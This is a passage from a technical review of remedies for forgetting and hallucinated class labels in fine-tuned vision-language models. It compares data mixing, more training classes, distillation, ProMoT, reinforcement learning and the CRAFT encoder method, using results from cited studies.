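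Li and colleagues also varied the share of added LLaVA-665K data from 3 to 70 percent. At 50 percent, accuracy on the ImageNet questions was within about one point of the accuracy from training on ImageNet alone. Raising the share to 70 percent did not further improve accuracy on ImageWikiQA. They plot these results but don't list the accuracies.

Mixing in general data is less certain to prevent a wrong label when the question does ask for a class. Yi and colleagues mixed two general examples with every picture of a dog, and their model still became much worse at naming birds. General examples teach the model that some questions need other kinds of answer, but not necessarily that a request to name an object can have an answer other than a breed of dog.

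### More classes in the training data

Training on many classes should help with this second problem, because each label then gets a smaller share of the examples and the model has to name a wider range of things. In *Prompt the Unseen*, Jung, Yu and Shim (2025) tested how well a projector trained on some classes works for others. They divided the object labels in Visual Genome, a dataset of photographs, into 1,780 classes for training and 1,246 held out from it. They sorted the labels by the similarity of their text vectors so that the two groups would differ in meaning as well as in name.

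They then trained only the projector, on about 700,000 labelled objects, and left the vision encoder and the language model frozen. In a test with four options, where guessing would score 25 percent, the standard model chose the right label for 84.2 percent of objects from the trained classes and 74.2 percent of those from the unseen classes. Across different encoders and language models, accuracy on unseen classes was 79 to 88 percent of accuracy on trained ones.

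Jung and colleagues identify diversity of class labels as a key factor in how well the projector generalises. This fits the idea that a projector trained on many classes learns a general mapping from images to words, while one trained on only ten digits can succeed with a much cruder mapping.

However, all four options in the test for unseen classes were unseen classes, so the model couldn't answer with a trained label. The test shows that the image vectors remain useful for new objects, but not what the model would call those objects if it had to write the name itself.

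### Keeping the output probabilities close to the original

Distillation acts on the output probabilities directly. A frozen copy of the model from before the new training serves as the teacher. Zhu and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever the model's probabilities move away from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q^{(\tau)}\,\|\,p^{(\tau)}\big)$$

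Here $q$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token and $p$ is that of the model being trained. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q_v \log(q_v/p_v)$, is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logits are divided by a temperature $\tau$ before softmax, and a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more weight. The penalty is averaged over the tokens in the answer. It uses only images from the new task, so the method doesn't need any of the original training data.

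The effect is easiest to see with $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$. For a training image with the correct token $y$, the total loss is then lowest at

$$p_y = \frac{1 + q_y}{2}, \qquad p_v = \frac{q_v}{2} \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

Suppose the teacher, shown a training picture of a cat, gives "cat" a probability of 0.40 and "kitten" 0.30. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as the probability of "cat" approaches 1, but with it, the loss is lowest when "cat" is at 0.70 and "kitten" at 0.15. The odds of "cat" against any other word are then 3.5 times the teacher's, which is a bonus of 1.25 to its logit. In the earlier example, "aircraft carrier" needed a bonus of about 3.4 to overtake "airplane", so 1.25 would not have been enough even if all of it had carried over to the new image.

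The protection is weaker for tasks where the teacher gives the correct label a very low probability. If that probability is 0.01, the best solution multiplies the label's odds by 101, a bonus of 4.6 in log-odds.

Zhu and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 2$. In their counting experiment, this penalty kept number words rare in captions and preserved accuracy on the other benchmarks. This result is good evidence for the explanation, because the penalty restricts only the outputs and leaves every MLP weight free to change.

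They compared distillation with three other common methods, all applied to the MLP layers. Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) blends the weights from before and after training, $\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$. It could preserve the other abilities better than distillation, but only with a carefully chosen $\alpha$ for each task. LoRA often learned the new tasks less well. A mixture of experts, which adds extra MLP layers and a small network that directs inputs to them, was the slowest to train. Distillation reliably reduced forgetting, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well. In an appendix on how the research developed, they call distillation the most effective of the methods they first tried, ahead of replaying old examples and the mixture of experts. They nevertheless prefer to train only the attention projections or part of each MLP,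 which balanced learning and forgetting better than LoRA or the mixture of experts, and at least as well as distillation or weight averaging.

Distillation also takes more compute, because the teacher has to process every example as well. On the same four processors, training the MLP layers ran at 1.44 examples per second without the distillation penalty and 0.81 with it.

### New facts interfere with similar old ones

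Distillation can also protect factual knowledge in text-only models. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, and testing it on other known facts held out of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93 percent while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high.

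With distillation, the drop was about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many of the new facts. The researchers also tried four methods that restrict the weights instead of the outputs: LoRA, weight decay, a penalty on the distance from an earlier version of the weights, and a variant of that penalty that protects important weights more. Final accuracy on the known facts was between 78 and 84 percent with these methods, compared with 78 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 91 percent for distillation. A penalty on distance applies equally to weight changes in every direction, including those that change the answers most.

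The gain from distillation was smaller but still clear on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with distillation.

To find out which facts the model forgets, the researchers taught it the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the identifiers. The model learned all of the new facts in both cases, so the loss was not simply due to a lack of capacity.

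They then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. The second column is the average cosine between the hidden states for these names and those for real cities before fine-tuning, and the last is the fall in accuracy on real places after 10,000 new facts:

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
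| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The paper's explanation closely matches the formula for a training step on the output matrix. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan in proportion to the dot product of the two names' hidden states. For an old fact $h$ and new facts $j$, let $S_h = \sum_j (k_j \cdot k_h)^2$ be the total squared overlap of their hidden states $k$. The paper estimates that the chance of losing the old fact rises with $\eta\sqrt{S_h}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and falls with the margin by which its answer led the next best one. A million new facts with little overlap can therefore cause less forgetting than ten thousand with a lot of overlap.

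The findings apply only partly to image labels. If fine-tuning raised the scores of all the trained answers equally, this test would not detect it, because the right answer is also a country. The experiment measures how new answers become attached to similar subjects. The equivalent for images is a model labeling a wolf "dog" more readily than "cat", not labeling an airplane as a digit.

To prevent hallucinated labels, the teacher should be a version of the model from before any training on those labels. In the experiment with 16,000 facts, the teacher had already learned the question format in one pass of training, so the penalty preserved that format along with the old facts. If a teacher already answered every prompt with a trained label, the penalty would preserve that behavior too.

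### A removable prompt for the format

Where distillation limits the shift towards the trained format, a method called ProMoT (prompt tuning with model tuning) tries to store the format outside the model. Wang and colleagues designed it after observing that mT5 learns the format of its training answers before it learns the task. It has two stages:

1. The developer freezes the model and trains only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before every input. These vectors need not correspond to any words.
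2. The developer freezes the soft prompt, leaves it in place, and trains the model itself.

Afterwards, the developer attaches the soft prompt for inputs from the trained task and removes it for everything else.

The formula for the common bonus suggests why the order matters. After the first stage, the soft prompt makes the model give nearly all the probability to the trained answers. The factor $1 - Kp$ is then close to zero, so the second stage should do little to raise those answers further and should mainly teach the model which one fits each input.

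These are the results for mT5 after training on RTE, where the only answers are "True" and "False". Every test prompt included one worked example. The first two rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last is a score for overlap with a reference summary.

| Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT, prompt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| Web questions | 9.70 | 0.05 | 11.07 |
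| News summaries | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |

ProMoT scored 92.78 percent on RTE with the soft prompt attached, compared with 92.06 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. When asked to summarise the report about Lewis Hamilton, the model now wrote that he had won the Italian Grand Prix instead of replying "True". It lost some ability to translate, but much less than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Simpler versions of the idea failed. Training the soft prompt and the model together gave a TriviaQA score of 0.75 percent, and using a fixed random prompt gave 0.83 percent. Adding a worked example in ordinary language to every training input gave 0.03 percent. The benefit therefore depended on first learning the format in a part that the developer could later remove.

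This is the most direct evidence that the format caused the loss, but it comes from older, text-only models. Wang and colleagues did not try the method on image labels. The method also requires the developer to know which inputs belong to the trained task, which is easy in a program with a separate classification function and harder in an open conversation.

### Reinforcement learning instead of imitation

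All of these methods train the model to imitate answers someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a task new to the model. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them, and asked Qwen2.5-VL to give the correct order as a list of digits. The untuned models solved none of the test puzzles.

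For each training puzzle, the model wrote four attempts. A program rewarded each attempt for the share of pieces in the right place, for a completely correct solution, and for following the required format. The advantage of attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raised the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowered that of the others. For imitation, the researchers used either answers alone or answers with reasoning that GPT-4o had written. They also tried correct solutions written by the model that had already learned the puzzles through reinforcement.

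The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, and the accuracy on RefCOCO, a test of locating an object from a description.

| Training | Puzzles, 3B | RefCOCO, 3B | Puzzles, 7B | RefCOCO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.8 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Reinforcement | 66 | 88.4 | 75 | 89.4 |
| Imitation of bare answers | 53 | 6.1 | 80 | 32.9 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o's reasoning | 70 | 74.2 | 78 | 52.5 |
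| Imitation of the reinforced model's solutions | 70 | 84.6 | 81 | 81.4 |

Reinforcement learning preserved the old ability almost completely, but took 27,360 steps. Training the models to imitate bare answers took 200 steps for the smaller model and 400 for the larger one, but did the most harm. Models trained this way often answered RefCOCO questions with a plain list of numbers, as in the puzzles, instead of labelled coordinates. This is similar to a hallucinated label, because the models used the format of their trained answers to answer a different question.

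The comparison between the first two methods isn't entirely fair. Reinforcement learning used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a penalty on divergence from the original model, while imitation used $10^{-5}$ and no penalty. The lower learning rate and the penalty should both reduce forgetting, as the results for learning rates and distillation show.

The last row avoids this problem because it used the same settings as the other imitation runs. The remaining advantage over GPT-4o's reasoning must come from the text itself. Zhang and colleagues found that the original model assigned a higher probability to the reinforced model's solutions than to GPT-4o's. They argue that such text conflicts less with the model's existing knowledge because it resembles text that earlier training had made likely. The reinforced model did not have to be good at the task. After one pass of reinforcement, it solved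 fewer than 5 percent of the puzzles, but its reasoning, paired with the correct answers, worked about as well for imitation.

Records such as "The object is a(n) airplane" most resemble the bare answers, which were the worst kind of data in this experiment. A developer could instead collect the model's own correct descriptions of the training images and fine-tune it on those. Zhang and colleagues did not test this method on image labels.

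### Adapting only the vision encoder

If hallucinated labels come from the language model's preference for certain words, one possible fix is to freeze the language model and improve its input. The 2023 results show that this isn't enough by itself, since training only LLaVA's projector changed the image vectors in ways that also lowered accuracy on other datasets.

*Decoupling Vision and Language* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restricts those vectors with a method called CRAFT. It works with models that have a codebook, a fixed list of 16,384 vectors. The model replaces each feature vector from the vision encoder with the nearest codebook entry before passing it to the language model. CRAFT trains only the encoder, so fine-tuning can change which entries represent an image but can't create new ones. The language model therefore still receives the kind of vectors it was trained on.

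Wu and colleagues trained models on datasets with short answers, then replaced the request for a short answer with "Justify your answer." Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each reply contained a real explanation. These are the results for photographs of car models, in percent:

| Model | Correct answers | Replies with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| VILA, untuned | 80.15 | 46.18 |
| VILA, language model trained with LoRA | 94.18 | 0.01 |
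| VILA, projector trained | 76.68 | 21.98 |
| VILA, vision encoder trained with a penalty on feature changes | 86.89 | 10.32 |
| VILA-U, untuned | 74.85 | 38.34 |
| VILA-U, vision encoder trained with CRAFT | 92.68 | 41.98 |

The LoRA model almost never explained its answer, while the CRAFT model was nearly as accurate and explained its answers slightly more often than before training. In the two rows in between, the language model was also frozen, but explanations still became much rarer. The codebook therefore seems to have an effect that freezing the language model does not. But other differences between VILA-U, which has a codebook, and VILA, which has none, may also matter.

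Wu and colleagues found the same contrast on flowers, dog breeds and medical images. Their test measures whether the model follows an instruction to explain, not how often it names a car in a picture of something else. CRAFT also can't fix models such as LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, whose projectors pass on continuous vectors without a codebook.

### The remedies and the causes they address

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence |
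|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate or mild LoRA | Larger weight changes than the task needs | Loss on new questions and images fell from 33.64 points to 1.51 and 2.97 in Li and colleagues, with letters as answers |
| General questions mixed into the data | A constant question that the model can ignore | Better answers to factual questions about familiar images in Li and colleagues, with little benefit from a second classification dataset |
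| More classes | A narrow set of answers | Accuracy on unseen classes at 79 to 88 percent of that on trained ones in Jung and colleagues, with no trained labels among the options |
| Distillation | A shift in the output probabilities | Little increase in number words in Zhu and colleagues, and a loss of known facts of 2 points instead of 15 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, on text only |
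| ProMoT | A format stored in the model's own weights | TriviaQA at 17.64 percent instead of 0.15 in Wang and colleagues, on older text-only models |
| Reinforcement learning, or imitation of the model's own solutions | Training answers that the model finds unlikely | RefCOCO at 88.4 and 84.6 percent instead of 6.1 in Zhang and colleagues, on puzzles |
| CRAFT | Image vectors unlike those the language model knows | Explanations in 41.98 percent of replies about cars, against 0.01 with LoRA, in Wu and colleagues, on different base models |
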